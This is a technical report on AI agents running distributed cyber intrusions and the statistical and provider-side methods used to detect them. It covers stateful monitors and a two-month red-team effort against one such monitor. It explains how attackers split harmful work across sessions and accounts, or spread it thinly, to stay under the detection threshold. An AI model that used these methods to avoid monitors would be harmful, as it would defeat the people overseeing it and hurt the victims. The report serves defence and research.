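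The trigger is harder to find in an AI agent than in a conventional program. Sunspot had to contain some test for the right source files, and an analyst with the program could look for it. An agent's decision depends on the model, its instructions, its notes and what it finds on the network that day. The model may be the same one that thousands of legitimate agents use, and the instructions may never state a condition for attacking. An investigator can run a captured agent in a copy of the network, but the result may vary from run to run. If the agent has a 1% chance of taking the harmful step in each run, there is a 37% chance that it never does so in 100 independent runs.

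Attackers have begun to use language models in otherwise conventional malware. Kutscher describes two families that query a model while running to avoid detection. QUIETVAULT, which steals credentials, looks for AI command-line tools that the victim has installed and uses them to search for configuration files. These programs show that an attacker can separate the code on a machine from the model that makes decisions, although they don't wait to gather all the access they need before acting.

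An agent that makes its own decisions cannot hide its purpose as fully as Riordan and Schneier's programs could. Those programs did not need their purpose until the right facts appeared, so it could stay hidden until then. An agent has to read its goal to judge whether it has enough access to achieve it. Whenever it makes that judgement, its goal and notes must be legible to the model, and so to anyone who obtains them at that point. If the agent uses a commercial model, the provider receives them too. A plan in plain language may even be easier to understand than a logic bomb in machine code.

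Agents can also misjudge whether they are ready. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work. An agent that wrongly concluded it had everything it needed might act too early and set off an alert. In the known cases, agents generally used new access at once, so there is little direct evidence of how well they would judge when to end a long wait.

### The cost of waiting

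Access does not last. Employees change passwords, sessions expire and administrators close old accounts. A simple model, offered as an illustration with invented rates, shows what this does to an attacker who needs several permissions at once. Suppose the attacker loses each permission at an average rate *m* and regains a lost one at rate *r*. Each permission then lasts 1/*m* on average and stays missing for 1/*r*, so the attacker has it for a share *r*/(*r* + *m*) of the time. If *k* permissions come and go independently, the attacker has all of them for a share

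$$P_{\text{all}} = \left(\frac{r}{r+m}\right)^{k}$$

The table uses three permissions and a regain rate of one a week. It assumes that losses and recoveries are equally likely at any moment, and that the attacker starts with nothing.

| Average life of each permission | Share of time with all three | Average wait until all three are in place | Average time before one is lost again |
|---|---|---|---|
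| Four weeks | 51% | 15 days | 9 days |
| One week | 12.5% | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| One day | 0.2% | 26 weeks | 8 hours |

The relevant column depends on what triggers the attack. An attacker who must strike when a crisis begins, as Volt Typhoon apparently intended to, can't choose the day, so its chance of being ready is the share of time that every part is in place. At 0.2%, such an attacker would almost certainly fail.

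An attacker who can strike at any time needs to notice only one opportunity. If permissions last a day, a person who checks once a week would find all three in place in about one check in 512 (0.2%), or roughly once every ten years. An agent that watches constantly would get its first chance after about six months on average and have eight hours to use it. Constant attention may therefore be agents' main advantage in this kind of attack, and shortening permissions reduces the risk less than one would expect from the 0.2%.

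The attacker must also remain undiscovered for the 26 weeks. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, which is only roughly true of real intrusions, an intruder would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting that long with a median dwell time of 14 days. With the 122-day median for espionage, the chance would be about 35%. Frequent attempts to regain lost permissions would probably lower both chances, because each new login or request could raise an alert.

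Attackers can improve their odds by choosing permissions that last. Kutscher reports that intruders collect long-lived access tokens, which let a program use an online service without logging in again, and keys that developers have written directly into software. Having alternatives also helps. In the backup example, each of the three requirements had two possible sources. If the attacker pursues both sources of each, and every source lasts a day, the share of time with all three requirements met rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. An agent that can recognise substitutes it hadn't planned for could raise that share further.

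The independence assumption fails whenever one event affects several permissions. If all three come with the same account, the attacker gains and loses them together, and the share is 80% instead of 51%, or 12.5% instead of 0.2%. An attacker with an administrator's account can also restore other permissions, which raises their regain rate. But a security team that notices one stolen password may reset every password and watch for new attempts, so the attacker loses everything at once and regains it more slowly.

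Schedules can matter more than any of these rates. If approvals are valid only during office hours and the network path to the backups opens only at night, an attacker could have each for much of the week but never both at the same time.

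## Why an attack split into small steps is hard to detect

Agents that are waiting for a last permission have already left traces, such as logins, password resets and requests for approval. The company may therefore have records of the attack long before any harm occurs. The argument that it will miss them anyway has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each step resembles ordinary work.
2. Attacks are so rare that most alarms about single steps are false.
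3. Detectors judge each step separately.
4. The records that would link the steps are in different places or no longer exist.
5. Defenders therefore discover the whole attack late or never.

Luck can still expose an attack, as when a half-second delay exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, so the premises make early discovery unlikely but not impossible. Defenders have most control over how their detectors work. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) finds that research on intrusion detection still mostly classifies single network flows, machines or identities. It therefore matters a good deal how much defenders would gain by judging many steps together.

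### How closely a step can resemble ordinary work

A detector's scores have one distribution for harmless sessions, *P*, and another for attack sessions, *Q*. The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the area between the two curves:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use a standard result about the best possible test:

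$$\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} = 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

If half of all sessions were hostile, a detector's accuracy would be 1 minus the average of these two error rates. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2.

As a running example, suppose harmless sessions' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attack sessions score half a standard deviation higher on average. The TV is then about 0.20, so even the best possible detector would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

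Tavakkoli and colleagues apply the same limit to a group of agents that gather information about an online service through requests that each look harmless. In their version, *P* and *Q* cover everything the service can record about the requests. If the two are identical, no detector that uses only those records can do better than chance. The defender would then need other information that separates the groups, for example through stronger authorisation, or would have to disclose less or accept some leakage.

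Attackers may find it hard to achieve such a perfect match, because they want something that ordinary users don't. In the backup example, an administrator's login, a connection to the vault and an approved deletion are each routine, but the three together may occur only a few times a year. The premise is therefore plausible for single steps but much less so for the attack as a whole. The TV also depends on what the company records. Adding a field to a log either increases the TV or leaves it unchanged.

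### Rare attacks and false alarms

Real attacks make up far less than half of all activity. Suppose a company records a million sessions, 100 of which belong to attacks, and its detector has 20% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Attack sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 989,901 |

Only 0.2% of the alarms are real. An analyst with time to check 100 of them at random would have about an 18% chance of finding even one attack session. Accuracy doesn't help in judging such a detector, because one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. In the running example, the detector would do even worse, flagging only about three of the 100 attack sessions at a 1% false-positive rate.

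People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's error rates and forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) worked through the consequences for a small site with a few dozen computers. Each day, the site produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 daily events.

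| False-positive rate per event | Recall | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

The false-positive rate matters far more here than recall. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day. Of the detectors whose test results Axelsson reviewed, a few came close to 1 in 100,000, and several had rates ten to 1,000 times higher than that.

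Axelsson assumed reasonable rates rather than measuring them, and the detectors are now more than 25 years old. No experiments had tested how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

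An alarm doesn't have to settle the matter, though. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is expensive, or ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Repeated alarms show why patience can pay. With 20% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a detector flags several sessions in a row from the same account:

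| Alarms in a row | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% |

Rarity is therefore a serious obstacle only while the evidence about each suspect stays weak. Axelsson acknowledged that someone using a stolen identity may affect far more than ten records, which helps the defender in the same way. But a coalition that gives each account one step never produces four alarms on the same account, so the defender has to combine evidence from different accounts.

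### Adding up weak evidence

When a detector adds up *n* independent scores, the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of *n*. If *k* of the sessions belong to an attack and each is shifted by *μ* standard deviations, the total stands out by

$$z = \frac{k\mu}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations. With the right 100 sessions and a shift of 0.5, the attack adds 50 to the total, and the random variation is √100 = 10. The total is therefore 5 standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million harmless groups. If the detector also adds in 9,900 harmless sessions, the attack still contributes 50, but the random variation rises to 100. The total is now only half a standard deviation high, and harmless sessions would exceed that 31% of the time.

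| Sessions added up | Attack sessions among them | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

The best possible accuracy rises from 60% for a single session to 99.4% when the correct 100 sessions are judged together, although no individual session has become more suspicious. The table also shows that the defender's list of sessions doesn't need to be perfect, but it has to be fairly close.

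### Searching for the right group

A defender who doesn't know which sessions belong to the group might pick the 100 with the highest scores. But among 10,000 harmless sessions, the 100 highest scores would, by chance alone, have a total about 27 standard deviations above that of an average group of 100. A real attack at 5 standard deviations would not stand out.

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, analyse what it costs not to know the group. They imagine a list of *N* candidate groups of equal size, one of which may be contaminated. A scan test adds up the scores in each candidate group and takes the highest total. If all the sessions are harmless, that total is on average no more than √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above normal:

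| Candidate groups | Limit on the average highest harmless total |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 standard deviations |
| 1 million | 5.3 standard deviations |
| Every group of 100 among 10,000 sessions (about 10²⁴²) | 33 standard deviations |

An attack that scores 5 standard deviations above the mean would usually stand out from 1,000 candidate groups, but could easily be missed among a million. Defenders can shorten the list with information independent of the scores, such as which accounts share a machine, a payment card or a source of approvals. Narrowing the list to 1,000 plausible groups helps far more than slightly improving the score, provided that one of those groups is close to the real coalition.

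*On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses a scan threshold with a similar logarithmic term for a wider family of distributions than bell curves. Addario-Berry and colleagues point out that the search can take too long to be practical for some kinds of candidate group.

Even a defender who knows which group to test cannot detect an arbitrarily weak attack. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that, for groups of 100, if the attack causes a shift of less than about 0.11 standard deviations, the false-positive and miss rates of the best test add up to at least one half.

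### Making each step smaller

This limit matters because an attacker can spread the same work over more sessions. The 100 sessions in the running example add 50 to the total. If the attacker spread that 50 over 400 sessions, at 0.125 each, the total for the right group would stand out by only 2.5 standard deviations. With 10,000 sessions, it would stand out by 0.5 standard deviations.

Bash and colleagues studied a similar trade-off in radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message through background noise while Willie, a warden, listens for any transmission. At a fixed power, Willie's total evidence grows in proportion to *n*, the number of times Alice uses the channel. But when the signal is weak, the evidence from each use is proportional to the square of the signal's power, so halving the power cuts the evidence to a quarter. Alice can therefore hold Willie's total evidence constant by making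 her power proportional to 1/√*n*. The amount she can safely send then grows with √*n*, so she needs four times as many uses to hide twice as much. This is called the square-root law. If she sends more than it allows over a long enough period, either Willie will almost certainly detect her or Bob won't be able to read the message.

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker found the same relationship for messages hidden in ordinary files. An investigator scores every photograph on a suspect's computer and combines the scores, a method called pooled steganalysis. *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) describes much the same two-step design as typical today. In Ker's analysis, the amount of hidden data that escapes detection grows roughly with the square root of the number of photographs. By analogy, an intruder could hide about twice as much malicious activity in an organisation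 with four times as much activity overall.

Spreading data as thinly as possible was often not the hider's best choice. If the warden merely counts positive scores, a few photographs filled with hidden data are harder to detect than many slightly altered ones. If the warden averages the scores, it makes no difference how the data is spread. A more sophisticated test compares how well the scores fit the presence or absence of a hidden message. It is weakest when a large message is concentrated in a few photographs or a small one is spread thinly across many. A defender who combines scores in only one way may therefore miss an attack that another method would find.

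Pooling also magnifies small errors in the detector. In Ker's main set of 14,000 photographs, the detector's average error was only 0.00018, on a scale where 1 means a full photograph. For some other kinds of image it was 0.005 or more, and pooled tests of large collections produced large numbers of false positives. In the running example, if a software update raises every harmless score by 0.05 standard deviations, the total for 10,000 sessions will be 5 standard deviations too high even without an attack.

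*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) makes the same condition explicit. In its model, Willie first subtracts everything he can predict about legitimate transmissions, and the variation that remains determines how much Alice can hide. A company that can predict its ordinary activity well therefore leaves less room for an attack. The result applies only if Willie knows how large the remaining variation is. The paper also cites earlier work on a sender who secretly chooses one of many time slots. Under the scaling in that work, a million slots allow at most about 41% more hidden data than a thousand, so the gain is small.

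These laws describe intrusions only roughly, because Alice can make a radio signal as weak as she likes, but an agent can't scale down a discrete action such as a login in the same way.

### Detecting an attack without identifying its members

A defender can sometimes tell that an attack is under way without being able to tell which sessions belong to it. Suppose 1,000 out of a million sessions belong to an attack, and they score on average 2.04 standard deviations higher than harmless sessions. Donoho and Jin (2004) used these numbers in a simulation in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. Without the attack, about 1,350 sessions would score more than 3 standard deviations above the harmless average. With it, about 1,516 would. That increase is 4.5 times the count's standard deviation, so the defender has good reason to believe that something is wrong. But only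 11% of those 1,516 sessions belong to the attack, and more than 800 of the attack sessions score below that level.

Donoho and Jin's method, higher criticism, repeats this comparison at many thresholds and uses the largest discrepancy. It doesn't require knowing in advance how many sessions belong to the attack or how far they are shifted.

To find out when any method can work, Donoho and Jin let the share of attack sessions be *n*<sup>−β</sup> and the shift be

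$$\mu = \sqrt{2r\ln n}$$

A larger *β* means a rarer attack, and a larger *r* means a stronger trace. As *n* grows, reliable detection becomes possible if *r* is above the following boundary and impossible if it is below:

$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary, as does the best possible test for an attack of known size and strength. Adding up evidence from every session fails throughout this range, for the reason the pooling example suggests. Checking only the highest score is enough for the rarest attacks, where *β* is at least 3/4, but it ignores useful evidence when attack sessions are more common.

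Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, add boundaries for identifying the members. A defender can find most of them if *r* is greater than *β*, and all of them if *r* is greater than (1 + √(1 − *β*))². For 100 attack sessions among a million, *β* is 2/3, and the boundaries translate into these shifts:

| Shift of each attack session, in standard deviations | What the scores allow |
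|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | No reliable detection |
| 2.1 to 4.3 | Detection of the attack, but not identification of its members |
| 4.3 to 8.3 | Identification of most members |
| Above 8.3 | Identification of all members |

In the second band, any list of suspects would contain about as many errors as there are attack sessions, so the defender would make almost as few mistakes by naming nobody.

The detection boundary applies to a defender who has only a list of scores and doesn't know which sessions belong together. The running example's shift of 0.5 is far below that boundary, yet the same 100 sessions stood out at 5 standard deviations when the defender knew they belonged together. Information that links sessions can therefore reveal attacks that no analysis of the separate scores could find.

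The figures are approximate, because the theory describes what happens as the number of sessions grows without limit. Donoho and Jin warn that near the boundary, the number of sessions needed can become enormous. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the result well beyond bell curves, which matters because security scores seldom follow one. But the defender still needs to know how harmless scores are distributed, because in a real company a new program could easily produce 166 extra high scores.

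An alarm is still useful if it doesn't identify the attackers. In the simulation's example, attack sessions make up 0.1% of all sessions but 11% of the 1,516 with high scores, so a slower and more expensive check of those 1,516 may be worthwhile. A company could also respond without identifying anyone, by replacing all its passwords or suspending deletions for a day. These measures disrupt everyone's work, so managers will want to be confident that a software update didn't cause the excess.

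### Scattered and deleted records

Defenders can link sessions only if they still have the records. Suppose the 100 attack sessions are spread evenly over a year, and the company deletes its logs after 90 days. At any time it has records of about 25 of them. Together these stand out by 2.5 standard deviations instead of 5, even if the company knows which sessions belong to the attack. If the attack is also divided equally among four organisations, each has records of about six sessions, which stand out by only 1.2 standard deviations, and one in nine harmless groups of the same size would look at least as suspicious.

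Companies can avoid some of this loss by keeping logs for longer, or by keeping a running total of each account's scores after deleting the details. Four organisations could pool their totals without exchanging logs and recover the full 5 standard deviations. But a total doesn't show which accounts belong together. To link them, a company needs the addresses, times and shared files, which it has deleted or another organisation holds. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the link came from two stolen credentials that appeared in both companies' evidence. How long a company keeps its own logs is largely its choice, based on cost and privacy, but it has little control over another organisation's records.

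### Whether more steps mean more chances to be caught

The opposing argument extends the earlier point about a 32-step intrusion: more steps and more agents give the defender more chances to detect the attack. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *p* of exposing the attack, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, an attack of 100 steps has a 63% chance of being exposed, and one of 300 steps has a 95% chance. The formula is correct, but it is easy to use the wrong value of *p*.

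In the running example, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags each attack session with a probability of 3.4%, so the chance of at least one alarm in 100 attack sessions is 97%. But 100 harmless sessions also have a 63% chance of setting off an alarm, and the analysts have about 10,000 other alarms to deal with. The attack is exposed when someone investigates a step and understands it, so *p* should be the probability of that. If the analysts investigate 1% of alarms and always recognise a real one, *p* falls from 3.4% to 0.034%, and the chance of exposure falls from 97% to about 3%.

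It also matters how *p* changes when the attacker divides the work further. The table starts with ten steps that each have a 10% chance of exposing the attack:

| Steps | *p* stays the same | *p* falls in proportion to the number of steps | *p* falls with the square of the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |

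The opposing argument is clearly stronger if *p* stays the same. *LPD Communication* (2019) gives the equivalent result for radio, that a warden eventually detects any sender who keeps transmitting at a constant power. Many steps of an intrusion leave a minimum trace, because an agent must log in, open a connection or ask a colleague for approval. But if an attacker can keep dividing the work into less conspicuous pieces, extra steps add little risk or even reduce it. Reading a large set of documents is easier to divide this way than obtaining an administrator's account.

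The steps also need to be reasonably independent for the chance of exposure to build up. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company's detector can recognise this kind of attack. If it can, each step has a 5% chance of exposing the attack, and otherwise the chance is zero. The average chance per step is 1.5%, which would give a 78% chance of exposure over 100 steps if the steps were independent. The true figure is about 30%, because extra steps don't make exposure more likely when the detector can't recognise the attack. Detectors can have large blind spots. In Tavakkoli and colleagues' tests, a detector that caught every attack of the two kinds it had trained on caught only 3% of the others.

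More agents produce more evidence, but a detector has to be able to combine it. In the same tests, which used simple scripted programs instead of AI agents, larger groups were not consistently easier to detect. A detector that accumulated several kinds of weak evidence was ineffective against groups of 10 or 100 but caught 86% of attacks by groups of 10,000. Another caught 53% of attacks by groups of 100, 34% by groups of 1,000 and 57% by groups of 10,000.

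Defenders can take advantage of the number of steps in an attack by creating alarms that almost never go off by accident, such as one triggered by any use of an account that no employee has reason to use. If each step carries a 2% chance that an agent tries such an account, an attack of 100 steps has an 87% chance of triggering the alarm. Analysts can investigate every alarm because false ones are so rare.

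The warning must also come early enough to stop the attack. If each step has a 1% chance of exposing the attack, the chance of exposure at some point in 100 steps is 63%, but that includes exposure at the harmful step. If the security team needs as long to respond as the agents need for their last 20 steps, the attack must be exposed within the first 80, and the chance of stopping it falls to 55%.

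## Detection by the companies that provide the AI models

An agent that uses a commercial AI model sends its work to the model's provider before each action. The provider may therefore be able to stop an attack before the victim's detectors have anything to examine.

### What a provider can see

Each time an agent chooses an action, the provider's servers receive its instructions, its notes and the results of its earlier actions. The provider may therefore have a written explanation of what a login is for, even when it appears in the victim's log only as a valid login.

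The provider can also see work that never touches the victim's network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group that the company links to Russia. The group's agents tested whether security products detected their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, whereas each victim could at best have discovered the attack on itself. In a second espionage operation, the agents saved target lists and stolen credentials between sessions, which gives a defender who sees these notes something close to a list of the access the attackers have gathered.

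But a provider can't tell whether a command looked normal among the victim's other traffic, or see what the attackers do without its model. Attackers can run the orchestrator on their own computer, keep the plan there and send out only separate tasks. They also use other people's accounts. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. During that time, the work appeared in the provider's records as the key owner's.

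### Monitors that read one session

Monitors that score one session at a time have become accurate and need little computing power. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier from the AI company Reflection AI that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful excerpts from agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. In a test with 64 simultaneous users and one extra processor, it reduced the system's output by 0.6%.

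However good the classifier is, it can detect an attack only if a session contains something recognisably harmful, and a distributed attack may have no such session.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap. In the test attack, an orchestrator divided hacking puzzles among sub-agents in separate accounts, each with a limited view of the goal. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught almost every attack that an agent divided into steps within one session, but only 20% of the distributed ones. The distributed agents could take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected them. On average, the monitor caught the single-session attacks while the agent was still gaining access, but the distributed agents could complete essentially the whole exploit.

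### Earlier attempts to add memory

Researchers had already tried to make monitors consider more than one request at a time. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) worked on lightweight monitors for tasks that an attacker splits into steps within one conversation. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) extended monitoring to all of a user's requests. Its monitor kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, and a language model judged them together. A monitor that keeps the most recent prompts instead can lose old evidence during a long run of harmless requests.

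When a large language model judged users' histories instead of single prompts, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The method also assumes that the provider can trace all the prompts to one user, which fails when a coalition uses many accounts.

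Anthropic's Clio compares conversations from different users. It summarises them, groups the summaries by meaning and gives staff an overview of the groups. *Clio* (2024) describes a large group in which many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio is much less suited to detecting intrusions, because it finds patterns across many conversations and isn't useful for rare behaviour. Regrouping all past conversations is also too slow for deciding whether to allow a request as it arrives.

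### How the stateful monitor works

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 is a stateful monitor, meaning that it keeps evidence from earlier sessions and other accounts. It handles each request in up to five steps:

1. **Suspicion score.** A language model reads the current session and rates it from 0 to 1.
2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the session into a list of *d* numbers, *e*<sub>t</sub>, so that sessions with similar meanings have similar lists.
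3. **Nearest cluster.** The monitor compares this list with the centre *c*<sub>j</sub> of each cluster of earlier sessions and chooses the most similar:

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\,\langle e_t, c_j\rangle$$

   If even that cluster is not similar enough, the session starts a new one.

4. **Accumulated evidence.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious sessions, without duplicates and in order of their scores. The monitor adds up the highest scores and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires several earlier sessions to have reached a minimum score.
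5. **Review across sessions.** A language model reads the current session alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow the request. This happens if the cluster has enough evidence, or if the current session is suspicious but not suspicious enough for the monitor to refuse it outright.

In an invented example, three accounts ask agents to check an administrator's login, test a connection to a backup vault and draft a request to delete old copies. Their sessions score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, all below the 0.8 at which the monitor refuses a single session. If all three mention the same backup system, they may end up in one cluster with a total score of 1.35. That is above the review threshold of 1.2, so the language model would read them together and could recognise an attempt to erase the backups. If the sessions had little in common, they could end up in different clusters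 and might never be reviewed together.

The cost of handling one request is

$$\text{cost} = C_{\text{score}} + O\big(M(d + \log M)\big) + q\,C_{\text{review}}$$

The first term covers computing the suspicion score and doesn't grow with traffic. The second covers comparing the session with the *M* cluster centres and sorting the results. In the last term, *C*<sub>review</sub> is the cost of a review, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 if it doesn't.

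Most of the saving in computation comes from the clusters. With 100,000 earlier sessions, 1,000 clusters and a list of 1,000 numbers describing each session, comparing a request with the cluster centres takes about a million multiplications. Comparing it with every earlier session would take 100 million, and regrouping all the sessions would take around 10 trillion. Brown and colleagues found that the response time stayed close to that of a standard monitor for about 99% of requests. At a service with ten million requests a day, the remaining 1% would amount to 100,000 slower requests.

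### Results with 10 and 100 times more harmless traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among recorded sessions of coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations in which it refused a request. The standard and stateful monitors used the same language model.

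| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was better in every comparison, though by less than one might expect from the earlier 20% figure. In this test, the standard monitor caught as many as three-quarters of the campaigns with a false-positive rate under 3%. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since even a weak monitor gets several chances to refuse something in a campaign with many sessions.

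Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. With 10 times as much harmless traffic, it caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of about 3%. With 100 times as much, the false-positive rate was 4.3% when it caught 85%. Real attacks are probably much rarer than in either test. At a false-positive rate of 4.3%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse something in 43,000 of them. A provider would more plausibly use the monitor to choose which accounts to investigate.

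Time to detection also improved. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor needed 25.4 harmful steps at the 99th percentile, which describes the slowest cases, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Brown and colleagues counted a missed campaign as detected at its end, so a monitor that catches more campaigns will look faster even if it's no quicker on the campaigns that both catch.

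The experiment used GPT-5.2 for the sub-agents and GPT-4.1 mini for the monitor, both well behind current models. Better agents may need fewer steps and leave less evidence, but a better monitor may also infer more from that evidence, so it isn't clear whether newer models would make these attacks easier or harder to detect.

The attacks were capture-the-flag puzzles, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The monitor's policy prohibited solving them. The puzzles are a reasonable substitute for the technical work of an intrusion, but not for its length. The experiment did not test how long the monitor keeps its evidence, which would matter against a coalition that waits months for a permission. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, so the false-positive rates are weak evidence of how the monitor would treat professional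 penetration testers.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and the clusters, and could reset the monitor's memory whenever they liked, so they had far more information than a real attacker normally would.

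The testers found that related sessions could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous sessions could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to check several related clusters and show the reviewer only the most suspicious evidence.

The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to manipulate the reviewing model, and all 29 in which they divided a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, because testers reused variations of the same attempt under different user names. The rate at which the monitor flagged requests rose as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose at first and then levelled off.

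These results come from several versions of the monitor, and the testers were among the paper's authors. A new team attacking only the final version would provide stronger evidence. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Linking accounts in practice

Providers can also link accounts through details other than the content of their sessions, since the accounts may share a payment card, a device or a network address. Anthropic says it uses such metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of accounts, then tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

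Anthropic's largest published cases concern illicit distillation, the covert collection of a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic attributes one such campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and its requests contained a fixed prompt. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The company also says that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is about six requests per account per day, so the volume of any one account would have been little help in detecting the activity.

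Anthropic's success with these networks may not carry over to intrusions, because a dozen agents leave far fewer sessions to compare than thousands of accounts do. Anthropic does find intruders, though, and banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 after automated detection and staff investigations. It concluded from these accounts that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones.

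*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a provider can learn when metadata reveals no links between accounts. The study added simulated distillation campaigns to real chat logs. Its most robust detector looked for accounts whose topics differed from ordinary use in the same way. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, the detector caught simple campaigns every week, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that scored each account separately had caught almost none in earlier weeks.

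But the campaigns' accounts made up 14 to 50% of each sample. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

Detection improves considerably when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. With 30% of them identified, the method could recover 96 to 100% of the total, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. A single stolen card or shared address that links accounts could therefore help more than better analysis of the text. This fits the earlier finding that detection depends heavily on knowing which sessions belong together. Khilar also advises providers to keep old reference data, because a monitor that learns only from recent weeks can come to treat a growing campaign as normal.

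### Sharing evidence between providers

When an attacker uses models from three companies, each company has only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker stole access keys for several providers at once.

Public reports can help providers connect the parts of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report from Anthropic enabled OpenAI to link an influence operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Such reports are useful for attribution, but much too slow to stop an intrusion that takes hours.

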